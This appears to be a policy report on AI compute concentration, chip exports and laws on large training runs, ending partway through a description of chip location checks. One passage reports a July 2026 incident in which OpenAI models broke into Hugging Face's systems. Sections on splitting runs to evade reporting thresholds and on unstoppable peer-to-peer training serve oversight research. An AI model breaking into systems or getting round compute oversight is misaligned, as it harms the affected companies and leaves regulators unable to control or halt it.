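Anthropic also plans to control more of its own capacity through its Anthropic Direct programme. Partners would provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic would lease the computing equipment for five years at a cost of $125 billion before interest. Its main infrastructure partners this year include Broadcom, with $42 billion in potential financing, Google, with $20 billion, and Amazon, with $15 billion. Anthropic may therefore gain more control over the equipment but still depend on Google and Amazon, its competitors,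 for financing.

The political and military risks could be greater. If governments and businesses come to rely on AI for essential work, an owner of large clusters could cut off a rival, a critic or a whole country. Musk's claim that he could take back Anthropic's chips if its AI harmed humanity shows how much might depend on one person's judgement. A government with far more computing power than others could run more AI systems for surveillance, cyberattacks or weapons research.

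Courts, contracts and elections can restrain these uses, and dividing the chips among rival states could create a faster arms race, with more parties needed for any agreement. These restraints are more reliable against companies than against governments, because a government can change the laws that limit it. The case for concentration therefore depends heavily on whether someone outside the controlling government can check how it uses its power.

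Finally, customers can lose service if a dominant supplier fails. Large developers reduce this risk by using several clouds, but smaller customers often can't afford to. Having more cluster owners would do little to reduce dependence on Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. A serious design flaw in those chips or an interruption to their production would affect most cluster owners at once.

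### What can countries without large clusters do?

Sovereignty over computing power means being able to run important AI systems without another country's permission. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers jurisdiction and ownership, from operational sovereignty, the ability to monitor and control the machines. For example, a country could have its own privacy laws and a large data centre within its borders, but a foreign operator might still be able to disconnect the country's users.

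Cruzes treats sovereignty as a matter of degree. He expects data analysis without a deadline to be easy to move between places, inference harder and training hardest. A country might therefore be able to run AI for its hospitals but not train a large model. This is a useful way to set priorities, though Cruzes overstates how firmly training is tied to one site. A country with operational control of its clusters may also still need foreign chips to replace old ones.

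Training a frontier model from scratch may not be necessary. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how the information company Thomson Reuters adapted an open-weight Alibaba model for legal, tax and other professional work. The team never had more than 368 Nvidia B200 GPUs, roughly a thousandth of Fairwater Atlanta's capacity. The final training run cost under $450,000, and the whole project about $40 million.

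On the team's own tests, the average score rose from 73.0 for the Alibaba model to 78.5 for the team's version, compared with 79.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Many of the tests covered legal work, which favours a model trained for it. The team's version scored lower on coding, at 39.9 compared with 43.9 for the Alibaba model. The result is good evidence that an institution can build a strong specialist model cheaply, but weaker evidence that it can match the frontier generally. The approach also depends on someone else continuing to release open models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control what data Alibaba used and still depend on critical hardware.

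Public clusters give researchers and small companies computing time they couldn't otherwise afford. Britain's Isambard-AI opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, less than 0.4% of Colossus 2's present capacity. Reflection AI pre-trained Beam on a similar number of GPUs, but it could dedicate them to that one run for three weeks, while a public machine has to serve many projects at once. Shared programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource pilot, which offers researchers time on government machines and donated commercial ones, also have to divide their capacity among many projects.

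The European Union has larger plans. In 2025 the European Commission proposed AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If built with Nvidia GB300s, each would have about 250,000 H100e, a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity. One site could easily train a model like Beam, and several could work together using DiLoCo methods. Governments would first have to agree on which model to train, who could use it and whether one project should get so much of the capacity.

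### Should the Gulf states get the chips?

In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates and the United States announced plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. Exports of advanced chips to the Gulf need American licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. That would be about 89,000 H100e per company, or 6% of Colossus 2's capacity. The planned campuses would need many times more.

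Supporters of selling American AI chips to Gulf states argue that these states have money, land and energy, and will build large clusters with or without American help. If the United States sells the chips, it can set security conditions and keep customers away from Chinese suppliers. American cloud companies would run many of the clusters, which would give the US government some influence after the chips are delivered.

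Critics fear that China could obtain the chips or rent access to them, and that spies could steal model weights. They also object to giving authoritarian governments more capacity for surveillance and military work. A host government can seize a data centre or pressure its staff, whatever the terms of the export licence. The sites could also be attacked, as energy facilities in the region have been.

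A host country has less control over a campus where an American company owns the chips, employs the operators and can withdraw the model weights than over one where a local company does all this. But the more control the foreign operator keeps, the less sovereignty the host gets for its money. A seized cluster could still be useful for years, because anyone with the necessary skills could load an open-weight model onto it. Remote shut-off would reduce that risk, but would also make the host more dependent on the country that controls the shut-off.

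The size of the campus matters too. A small cluster for local inference would give the host country a useful service but little capacity to train frontier models, while a 5 GW campus could change which countries can train the largest models. Supporters may therefore be right about some sales and critics about others, and a government that has licensed 35,000 chips still has to decide whether to supply a million.

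### Are several sites more secure than one?

Spreading a cluster across several sites makes it less vulnerable to fires, power cuts and physical attacks, but can make the model's weights easier to steal. With data parallelism between sites, each site has a complete copy of the model, so a thief only needs to break into the least secure one. If each of 23 sites had an independent 1% chance per year of losing the weights, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 21%. With pipeline parallelism between sites, a thief would get only some of the layers from each site.

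Reinforcement learning puts more copies of the model at the sites that generate attempts, and those copies need protection too. A developer that sends weight changes through shared cloud storage, as Cursor did, also has to protect that storage, although the changes would be of little use to a thief without an earlier copy of the model.

Encryption can protect the data on a link, but guards can't watch thousands of kilometres of fibre. If the sites are linked in a ring, one cut would slow traffic but leave them all connected. A second cut elsewhere in the ring would split them into two groups. A synchronous run would then have to stop or continue with one group, while sites training with DiLoCo could carry on separately for a while.

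A compromised site can also do damage without stealing anything, by sending false updates that the other sites merge into their copies of the model. A single owner can check its staff and software more thoroughly than a project open to strangers can, but it has to do so at every site and pay for guards, locks and cameras at each one. A few large campuses may therefore be a better trade-off than dozens of small ones, since losing one wouldn't end the run and the developer would have fewer entrances to defend.

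### More buildings or more owners?

Microsoft's AI WAN links sites in two states, and at least one has an outside landlord, but Microsoft still decides who uses the chips. Local governments and utilities gain some influence because they can delay a site or limit its power. Their influence and the landlord's shrink if a training run can continue when a site fails or is shut down, as Google's Decoupled DiLoCo allows.

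Distributed training could even increase the concentration of control over compute. A company with many campuses can combine them for a run that no single local grid could support, while a competitor with one small site gains nothing. Decentralised projects spread ownership, but so far they are much too small to offset this.

Tenants could gain some bargaining power, though. If Anthropic could spread one training run over chips from SpaceX, Amazon and Google, losing one supplier would slow the run instead of ending it. Each supplier would have less influence over Anthropic, even if chip ownership stayed the same. Spreading a run across suppliers is technically harder than linking one company's sites, because the suppliers use different chips and networks. The US Department of Energy's project with mixed GPUs only fine-tuned a small model.

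## Which laws apply to very large clusters and training runs?

The main AI laws in force in December 2026 regulate the developer of a model, and they mostly apply once the model's total training FLOP passes a threshold, regardless of how many sites the chips are on. Cluster owners have far fewer duties. A US order required them to report clusters above a certain speed, but the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025, and nothing similar seems to have replaced it. Separate US export controls limit where advanced chips can go.

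### Why regulate computing power?

Compute governance means using control or knowledge of computing hardware to carry out AI policy. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, summarise the best-known case for it, which Sastry and eighteen other researchers made in 2024. They argue that computing power has four properties that make it easier to govern than data or algorithms:

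- It is detectable, because training an advanced model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity.
- It is excludable. A government can keep a chip away from someone, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a file of model weights.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and they know how fast each type works and how quickly it can exchange data with others.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. Very few companies can design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines that make them, and for some steps there is only one.

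Governments can use these properties in three ways. They can monitor computing use, for example by requiring cloud companies to report very large jobs. They can change who gets computing power by subsidising researchers or safety work, or by using a public reserve to speed up or slow down AI progress. And they can enforce rules, for example by withholding chips from a country. Some enforcement ideas are speculative, such as chips that can connect to only a few others, or a "start switch" that several parties would have to press together to begin a risky training run.

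Heim and colleagues also warn that these powers could expose private data, protect incumbent companies or help authoritarian governments. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, reviewing thresholds regularly and letting courts check regulators' decisions. The summary includes a warning to be suspicious of bias because several of the report's authors worked at OpenAI.

### What triggers each law?

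| Trigger | Main example | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's training FLOP | EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | Developer | In force in the EU and California; New York follows on 1 January 2027 |
| A cluster's capacity | US Executive Order 14110 | Cluster owner | Revoked |
| The sale or location of chips | US export controls | Exporter | In force, though the details change often |
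| A cloud customer's identity | Executive Order 14110 | Cloud company | Revoked |

The three laws in the first row have different thresholds and very different penalties:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Every provider above the threshold | Developers above it with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same |
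| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report serious incidents | Similar to California's |
| Maximum fine | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

### The EU AI Act

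The EU has two thresholds for training compute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as "general-purpose" if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the heavier duties in the table apply.

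The Commission expects a developer to estimate a model's total training compute before the main pre-training run, and to give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations. It allows the estimate to be off by up to 30%.

Passing the threshold creates a presumption, which the developer can contest by showing that its model is much weaker than the most advanced ones. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and safety measures that the developer has taken or plans to take don't count as evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are great enough.

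These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU amended the Act in 2026, but the postponements concern high-risk AI systems, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research Service timeline last updated in October 2026.

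The Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the developer is based. It may also cover some models that a company never releases, because the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to providing a service to others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) raises the question of unreleased models because of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

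### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. It places some duties on every developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

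As first enacted in December 2025, New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and over $100 million of computing to train. It also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul had already agreed with legislators to change the law. A $500 million revenue test replaced the cost thresholds for developers, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

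The final version of New York's frontier AI law, signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's, though repeat violations can bring higher fines. It gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The EU's fines could be much larger than California's or New York's, so a developer with customers in all three places has more reason to worry about breaking the EU's rules. The EU could fine a company with a global turnover of €50 billion up to €1.5 billion.

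### Clusters, chips and cloud customers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report clusters with a peak speed of more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and internal links faster than 100 gigabits per second. For 8-bit operations, that speed is equivalent to about 50,500 H100s. Colossus 2 now has 29 times that computing power.

The order counted only machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter". By the earlier power figures, a site with 40 MW of IT power and Nvidia's GB300 chips would have about 44,000 H100e, just under the limit. Twenty-five such sites could have worked on one model at 22 times the speed that triggered reporting, and the owner would not have had to report any of them as a cluster. A separate part of the order covered training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so the government might still have learned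 of a very large run. But a new rule based on cluster capacity would not be much use unless it counted linked sites together.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the order at least showed that governments can administer such reporting and that cloud companies can supply the information. Nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat.

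US export controls cover chips in two classes, 3A090 and 4A090, and the machines for making advanced chips. In the October 2023 version, the main test multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits per value. A chip scoring 4,800 or more was restricted, and an H100 scores about 15,800. A second test covered slower chips with high performance for their area. An exporter needs a licence to send restricted chips to certain countries or buyers, and a wilful violation can lead to a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

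The export controls don't depend on what anyone trains. Exporting a single restricted chip can require a licence, but a company that already has a million chips in Texas doesn't need one to start a training run. Ansari points out that the controls also rely on measures they don't include, such as checking who uses a chip after its sale or stopping a restricted company from renting similar chips through a cloud service. The US government has proposed rules on cloud access to prevent such rentals.

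Cloud companies can check their customers much as banks do, by finding out who each customer is, who owns it and what it wants the chips for. Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but no general federal duty of this kind seems to be in force now. Ansari describes a more targeted proposal by Egan and Heim, in which cloud companies would track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reached set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warning by dividing its work among several cloud companies, unless those companies shared their totals.

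China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules contain no compute threshold, so a small public chatbot can have more duties than a very large model that a company uses only for research.

### What is before Congress?

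The most detailed federal bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which a bipartisan group introduced in the House in July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and divides developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Added duties |
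|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Give a licensed independent organisation ongoing access to check safety measures |

Each violation could cost up to $1 million per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and breaking such an order could cost up to $10 million per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). No current US law described here includes a comparable power to stop a training run.

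In exchange, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks. It would displace much of SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits.

Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft bill. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that outside evaluators would need no licence under the draft, and that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft would also override the state laws and would never let the department set standards for evaluators. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. After criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the part on state laws.

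Neither proposal is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but that none had reached the floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors would then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed.

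### How would the laws count a run on three sites?

Suppose a Californian company with $1 billion in revenue trains a model for 20 days at two sites in Texas and one in France. It then improves the model with reinforcement learning and distils it into a smaller one. It plans to sell both models in the United States and Europe.

| Stage | FLOP | EU AI Act | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
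| Pre-training, first Texas site | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Counts | Counts |
| Pre-training, second Texas site | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Counts | Counts |
| Pre-training, France | 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning: generating attempts | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Counts | Probably counts |
| Reinforcement learning: updating the model | 0.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Counts | Counts |
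| Total for the large model | 11 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Above the threshold | Above the threshold if attempts count |

The Commission's method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time and the average utilisation, then adds up the results for different periods. It does not take into account where the chips are. Every operation counts the same, whether the chips use 8-bit or 16-bit numbers.

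DiLoCo doesn't appear to change the total either, even though each site trains its own copy of the model for a while. The guidelines require a developer that averages or merges weights to include the computing behind all of them. They don't name DiLoCo, but this wording appears to cover it, so a developer with three sites probably couldn't count each copy as a separate model with a third of the computing.

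In the EU, the company must notify the Commission before it starts training, because it knows that pre-training alone will use nine times the threshold. This duty applies because the company will sell the model in Europe. It would apply even if all the chips were in Texas, so the French site makes no difference. The owners of the three sites don't have to report the run if they only rent out the chips.

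In the two states, the result depends on whether the attempts generated during reinforcement learning count. Pre-training uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and updating the model brings the total to 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, which is still just under the threshold, but adding the attempts pushes it over. The natural reading of "computing for" reinforcement learning includes them, since the model can't learn without them, but neither state seems to have published counting rules as detailed as the Commission's. The question could matter for real models, as generating attempts took over half of the GPU time in Reflection AI's training of Beam. New York's Department of Financial Services could settle it for New York.

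Executive Order 14110 would have treated the sites separately. With the earlier assumptions of 35% utilisation and 80% goodput, the three sites would need peak speeds of about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> and 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second to finish in 20 days. Each speed is below the order's limit, although their total is nearly twice the limit.

Export controls would matter only if the company sent restricted chips abroad for the run. A site in France would normally be easier to supply than one in Abu Dhabi, where advanced American chips need a licence.

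### What happens when the company distils the model?

The company uses the large model to write training text, which takes 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and then uses 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train the small model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the computing used to build the large model doesn't count towards the small one. The computing used to generate the text does count if the text isn't public, and this includes any text that the company generates and discards. The small model's total is therefore 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, just above the EU threshold. If the company published the text, the total would fall to 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and the presumption of systemic risk would no longer apply, even though the model would be the same.

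The guidelines also leave open whether a small model distilled from a large one counts as a new model. They treat everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and they mention distillation as one reason why it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. The Commission could therefore treat the small model as a version of the large one and apply the same duties. A small model with its own large pre-training run would more clearly be a new model.

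Neither state's threshold would cover the small model on its own, since its total is about an eighth of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. New York's original clause on distillation probably would have covered it, if the model was about as capable as its parent. Training it would cost well over $5 million, since 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP costs about $23 million at the price Google pays SpaceX, if those chips are GB300s. The final law appears to have dropped the distillation clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives only a definition based on the computing used to train a foundation model.

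The answers also change if another company carries out the reinforcement learning. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The reinforcement learning here uses 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is below that limit of 3 × 10<sup>25</sup>. But if the second company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit for a model with systemic risk drops to a third of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which the reinforcement learning far exceeds. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore leave customers who modify its model with more legal duties.

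When many owners train a model together, the Commission usually regards the project's coordinator as the provider, though it decides case by case. Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, enough for the model to count as general-purpose but only about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold. If such a project had no coordinator, it would be much less clear who had to report.

### Is training FLOP still a good measure?

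Training FLOP is a poor measure of what a model can do, and it gets worse as better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Distillation can also transfer abilities to a model trained with far fewer operations. A specialised model can be dangerous at any size. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicted protein structures better than any human with fewer than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed.

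A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models over time. The one-gigawatt site in the earlier estimate would pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about five and a half hours of training and 10<sup>26</sup> in a little over two days. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the EU's threshold within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. The Commission listed a review among its 2026 priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but it doesn't seem to have changed the threshold.

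Thresholds can still be useful despite these serious objections, because a developer can estimate training FLOP before a run starts, when there is no model to test. Heim and colleagues also distinguish absolute from relative capability. A given level of ability becomes cheaper to reach every year, but as long as more computing produces better models, the most capable ones will still come from the few developers with the largest clusters. A threshold that rises over time can keep covering those developers, but it will miss the ever smaller runs that can produce a fixed dangerous ability, such as helping to design a biological weapon.

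The FRONTIER Act would adapt poorly as AI methods improve, because it would let officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations could produce a catastrophic model, they would need a new law to cover it. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, add benchmarks and designate individual models, so the EU's law will handle improving methods better if the Commission uses those powers.

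Laws could instead regulate developers by size. Revenue and spending are easy to audit, and a company can't get below a spending limit by dividing its chips among more sites. Size also indicates which developers can afford to comply. But it reveals little about any particular model, and revenue can be a misleading measure of size. A start-up that had spent $10 billion and sold almost nothing would be in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework.

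Another alternative is to test what models can do. This measures danger much more directly, but tests take time and skilled staff, and they may miss some of a model's abilities. The Commission acknowledges that outside evaluators are still developing and may use inconsistent methods. Even with good tests, regulators must decide which of the thousands of new models to test first, and training FLOP is still useful for that. All these laws also rely on the developer's own figure for training FLOP. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check these figures.

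## Can regulators still see and stop a run spread over many sites?

Regulators can usually see the sites behind a frontier training run, because it needs too many chips and too much power to hide easily. They often can't tell whether several sites are working on one model, and few have the legal power to stop the run. How much spreading a run over many sites weakens oversight depends mainly on who owns the chips and who coordinates the work.

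| | One company, several large sites | One customer, several cloud providers | Many independent participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the run | The sites are visible, their shared job less so | Only if providers compare records | Usually easy, because projects recruit in public |
| Measure it | From the developer's records | By adding up the providers' records | Roughly, from published settings |
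| Attribute it | Easy | Possible if identity checks work | The coordinator is known, participants often aren't |
| Stop it | Order the company to stop | Order the customer or every provider to stop | Through the coordinator, if there is one |

### A known company with several large sites

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told Transformer in 2025 that fears about distributed training were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own data centres that could supply a frontier run, even across several locations. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips end up. Building the sites in secret would also be difficult, because each would still be large and linking them would require major fibre construction.

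This is convincing for the largest runs, but the law also covers much smaller ones. At the 35% utilisation and 80% goodput assumed earlier, about 21,000 H100e can perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days. That is 1.4% of Colossus 2's capacity, and probably many more than a dozen organisations could assemble that many.

Detecting a site also reveals little about what its chips are doing. Ansari notes that electricity records and infrared images can expose a large cluster, but power use alone doesn't show whether it is training AI, simulating the climate or running financial models. No published study has measured how often these methods would raise false alarms.

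A chip count at least gives an upper limit on how much computation a company could have done. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 H100s can't have performed more than 1.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP at 8 bits in 100 days. To find out how much of its computation went into one model, a regulator needs the developer's records or help from its staff.

An order to the company can cover all its sites in one country. Sites abroad are harder to reach, and methods like Decoupled DiLoCo could let them continue the run after one government shuts down the sites on its territory. But the company still has offices, staff and customers, so a government can put pressure on it without reaching every chip.

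Transformer warned that monitoring could become harder with reinforcement learning, which needs less communication and therefore fewer large facilities and fibre works. This has partly come true. Cursor generated attempts on two continents and sent the new weights through ordinary cloud storage. But pre-training still requires many closely connected chips, which gives regulators more to look for.

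### A customer with several cloud providers

Kryś and colleagues worry about compute structuring, in which a developer splits a run among cloud providers so that each part stays below a reporting threshold. Training methods that need only infrequent data exchange make this more feasible, though the researchers don't know how likely anyone is to try it. Providers might detect related jobs from their network traffic, but only if they share information with each other.

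In late 2024 the policy writer Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that distributed training could defeat customer-identity rules. If only very large customers must identify themselves, evaders know what size to stay below. Ball didn't expect leading AI companies to evade the rules this way. He also wasn't sure that a run could span data centres with different owners or different types of chips. Projects have since done both, but well below frontier scale.

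Ball's argument is strongest against rules that count one customer's use at one provider. The EU, California and New York thresholds count a model's total training compute, so dividing the work doesn't remove the developer's duties, though it can make a false declaration harder to discover. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) evaluates whether developers could evade registration and monitoring by spreading out their hardware, and recommends countermeasures including whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting.

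Using cloud providers' records is the most practical response to runs spread over many sites. At 35% utilisation, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 40 million H100-hours, far more than most customers ever buy, so a run at one provider would stand out in that provider's billing records. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes identity checks, fraud detection, reports on high-risk customers and cooperation between providers.

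It is less clear how well providers can recognise a training run without looking at the customer's code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) cites classifiers that distinguished AI workloads with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, but warns that frontier jobs may behave differently. Even 95% could be too low. If one job in 1,000 is a reportable run and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, it would raise about 50 false alarms for every run it found. Checking only the largest customers would help a lot, but would miss a run split into parts that all looked small.

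*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists detecting deliberately divided workloads as an unsolved problem. Seferis and Fist are more optimistic in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*. They derive a detection method from what cloud providers can realistically observe, and find that it works efficiently in the evasion scenarios they analyse. Their results are a good reason to run a trial among real providers, but don't show that such a system already works.

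Cloud providers can stop a customer quickly by suspending its account, which they already do for other reasons. But the customer may then move to a provider in another country, and a customer using its own chips has no cloud account to suspend.

### Many independent participants

Decentralised projects have been easy to find so far because they advertise for participants and publish their results. They are also small, and most still have a coordinator that a regulator could contact or order to stop.

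Kryś and colleagues worry more about a future peer-to-peer network, in which participants check each other's work and combine their updates without a central server. If one participant obeyed a court order to stop, the others could continue. The researchers call this a threat to "shutdownability", the ability to halt an AI model that is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers didn't intend) or being misused.

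Once a model is trained, anyone can download it if its weights are open, but serving a large model to many users takes specialised clusters, which governments can find and regulate. Peer-to-peer inference, which splits a model across many machines, could remove that point of control. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that one country's rules lose effect when machines there hold only a fragment of the model, and that regulators would then have to rely on chip controls. Such networks would be slow, though, because the model is split between distant sites.

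Decentralised training could also spread advanced capabilities to more groups, especially if companies that now publish their weights stop doing so. But it would also make people and countries less dependent on a few AI companies, and hospitals or car makers could contribute to training without handing over private data. Kryś and colleagues don't take a position on whether decentralisation is good overall. They recommend asking how much it adds to existing risks, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay well behind the frontier and defences improve.

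*Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* argues that decentralised training would reduce frontier risk. Nobody has trained a frontier model this way, so neither this claim nor the fear of an unstoppable network has been properly tested. Because current projects are small, governments have a reason to monitor them without banning them.

### Is general computing too widespread to govern?

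Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, rejects the whole approach. In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), he argues that AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing and can't be separated from it, so governing AI would mean controlling chips, data, networks, cloud services and software. He thinks such proposals are often infeasible or require an extraordinary concentration of power, and would restrict free expression and competition. In *It's just distributed computing*, he adds that large machine learning applications have existed since the rise of the internet and caused the same public concerns.

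This is a strong objection to controlling every capable model. A government trying to do this would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. The objection is much less persuasive against rules for the largest clusters. Regulators can distinguish a campus with a million accelerators from a laptop, and five companies own most of the computing power that Epoch AI has counted.

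Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain useful for the foreseeable future. They argue that low-communication training changes where chips can be but not how many a run needs, and that the largest companies can combine the same methods with far more hardware. They suggest that regulators also consider memory speed and the links inside servers when setting these controls.

### Which tools are ready?

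Ansari rates twenty possible tools by readiness. "Near-term" tools need engineering but no basic research, while tools that need research have no working prototype. The table gives the ratings for the tools most relevant to a run spread over several sites.

| Tool | What it could do | Readiness | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud records | Show who uses how many chips | Available now | Each provider sees only its own customers |
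| On-site inspections | Confirm which machines are present | Available now | Slow and labour-intensive |
| Customer-identity checks | Show who is behind an account | Near-term | Need cooperation between providers |
| Chip registry | Add up an owner's chips across sites | Near-term | Needs accurate records after resale |
| Delay-based location checks | Rule out forbidden locations | Near-term | Don't show what a chip is doing |
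| Counters for operations on each chip | Measure a run directly | Needs research | Must resist tampering |
| Hardware licences and off-switches | Stop chips without permission | Needs research | Whoever controls them gains great power |
| Joint approval by several governments | Prevent a run from starting alone | Speculative | No prototype |

A chip registry would list each advanced chip's identity, owner and location from manufacture to disposal. If an owner had 20,000 chips at each of five sites, a regulator could see the total of 100,000 without finding every building. Registering chips at the factory is feasible because few factories make advanced chips. Keeping the records accurate is harder, since a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user.

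Inspectors could compare the registry with the machines on site. They would need to confirm that the equipment works and that its labels are genuine, because a 2026 US indictment accuses three men of deceiving inspectors as part of a smuggling scheme. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) also suggests asking owners to deliver randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. This would disrupt data centres very little. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs, staff already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

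One countermeasure under discussion is to have cluster thresholds count memory as well as speed, because memory limits how large a model a cluster can hold. But training a trillion-parameter model usually needs only 8 to 20 terabytes of memory, and one of Microsoft's 72-GPU racks has about 14. A threshold low enough to cover such training would therefore also cover many modest clusters used for ordinary work.

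Employees may know things that sensors can't detect, such as whether three sites share a model or whether the reported compute is false. Protection from dismissal and a confidential way to contact the regulator would make them more likely to come forward. Large runs involve engineers, network staff and accountants, so several people are likely to notice a false report. Relying on employees to report works less well when the run is organised by a small group of volunteers, or in a country where employees can't safely report their employer.

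### How does a location check work?

Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that identifies them. A delay-based check uses this key and the speed of light:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it.
3. The server measures the round-trip time and calculates the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

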